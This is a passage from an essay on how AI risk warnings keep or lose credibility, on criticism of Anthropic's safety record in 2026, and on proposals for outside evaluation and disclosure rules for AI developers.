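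The discounting also didn't last. By June 2026 the same administration was restricting Anthropic's models. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the danger surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #81*). If earlier disappointments had badly damaged the credibility of such warnings, one resignation shouldn't have had that effect. Officials might have acted sooner without the disappointments, but there is little evidence either way.

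Critics also tend to confuse warnings about risk with forecasts that AGI will arrive by a certain date, which are wrong if it doesn't. A warning that there is a 10% chance of disaster isn't wrong merely because the disaster didn't happen.

Suppose a listener sees a 50% chance that a forecaster is the one to trust, rather than a sceptic who thinks the event can't happen. If the forecaster gave the event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, that 50% should fall to 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1). If the forecaster gave it a 10% chance, the 50% should fall only to 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9). After ten separate warnings of 10% each, with no disaster, it should fall to 26%. Someone who keeps warning of unlikely catastrophes should therefore lose some credibility as they fail to occur, but much more slowly than someone who confidently names a date.

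In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it to produce fake text. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have called this a false alarm ever since, but they are confusing a warning with a forecast, because OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible. Amodei did make a forecast in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. For the industry as a whole, he was wrong. But by October 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's own code, according to the company's filing. He was right about the direction, so a government would have been wrong to ignore him for missing the date.

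Some warnings also fail to come true because people act on them. Companies spent enormous sums fixing the Year 2000 bug, very little broke, and many people concluded that there had never been a serious problem.

Speakers can protect their credibility by attaching a probability and a date to a warning. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, as writing in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If that hasn't happened by 2036, it will barely count against him. When a speaker says only that "AI could kill everyone", listeners have nothing specific to hold the speaker to, and they will probably remember the warning as a prediction.

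### The November 2026 statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the sentence on extinction that Amodei signed in 2023. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using safety to court investors and employees while weakening its own pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

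More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that they otherwise agree on little. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Steven Pinker has spent years playing down the danger. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, also signed. Such broad agreement is impressive as a judgment of Anthropic's conduct, but it is almost no evidence of how dangerous self-improving AI is, because the signatories would give very different answers to that question.

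Anthropic's documents support much of the first charge. The company said in its filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up also supports the charge. The charge about weakened pledges is largely accurate too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause by itself if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Daily AI Bites.

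Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. A spokesperson told Nolan later that month that the company had sought a "race to the top" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety too. Amodei had made the same case in more detail in October, replying to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin. He argued that this strategy works far better for a company in the lead, and listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

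The race to the top has had some success, since a dozen companies now publish plans for managing severe risks. But by Kaplan's account, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of its rivals, which it would not have needed to do if they had followed its example on this point, the one that mattered most. A strategy that requires a company to stay in front also gives it a reason to speed up whenever a rival does, which is how the teams in Armstrong's model end up with so little safety.

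In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), takes a more careful ethical position than the statement did. He isn't sure whether it is wrong to build something so dangerous if you would do it more safely than your competitors, but he is sure that anyone who does has a duty to try to change the situation that supposedly forces them to. By that standard, even if developing AI is acceptable, a company can fail in its duty by circulating a bill that leaves out its leader's own proposal to slow down.

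### What developers can contribute

Without special access, nobody outside an AI company can see how much of its research is automated, which tests its models have failed, or what its staff are worried about. METR could estimate Anthropic's speed-up only because it had such access, and outsiders may learn of a dangerous ability months after the developer does. Leaving the companies out of the discussion would remove much of the best evidence. They should answer questions fully, but they should not make the policy decisions.

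The two sides agree on more checks than the argument over Anthropic suggests. In January 2026 Amodei called for laws that would make every leading developer publish what it learns about its models' risks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic also lists outside organisations that have tested its models, including METR and the British and American government institutes. Most critics would welcome such laws and outside testing but consider them far too little. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, wants the company to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to push for binding laws that make its rivals stop too. More than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Coxon, demanded a ban. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harms its chatbot can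 do now. Salvaggio wants workers and other people AI will affect to help set research goals.

They also disagree about who should pay the evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay them as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Before 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies on similar terms and could switch to another agency, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bad mortgage securities. A levy on developers, with a regulator assigning the evaluators, would avoid that problem at little extra cost.

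If knowing a rival's exact position makes developers cut corners, they should report some of what they know to a regulator in confidence and publish the rest. A company should give investors and legislators the same warnings it gives the public, with the same probabilities and dates. People can already compare some of what a company tells each audience. US law penalises companies that mislead investors, so when Anthropic's lobbyists seem to contradict its filing about how close self-improving AI is, a legislator should start with the filing.
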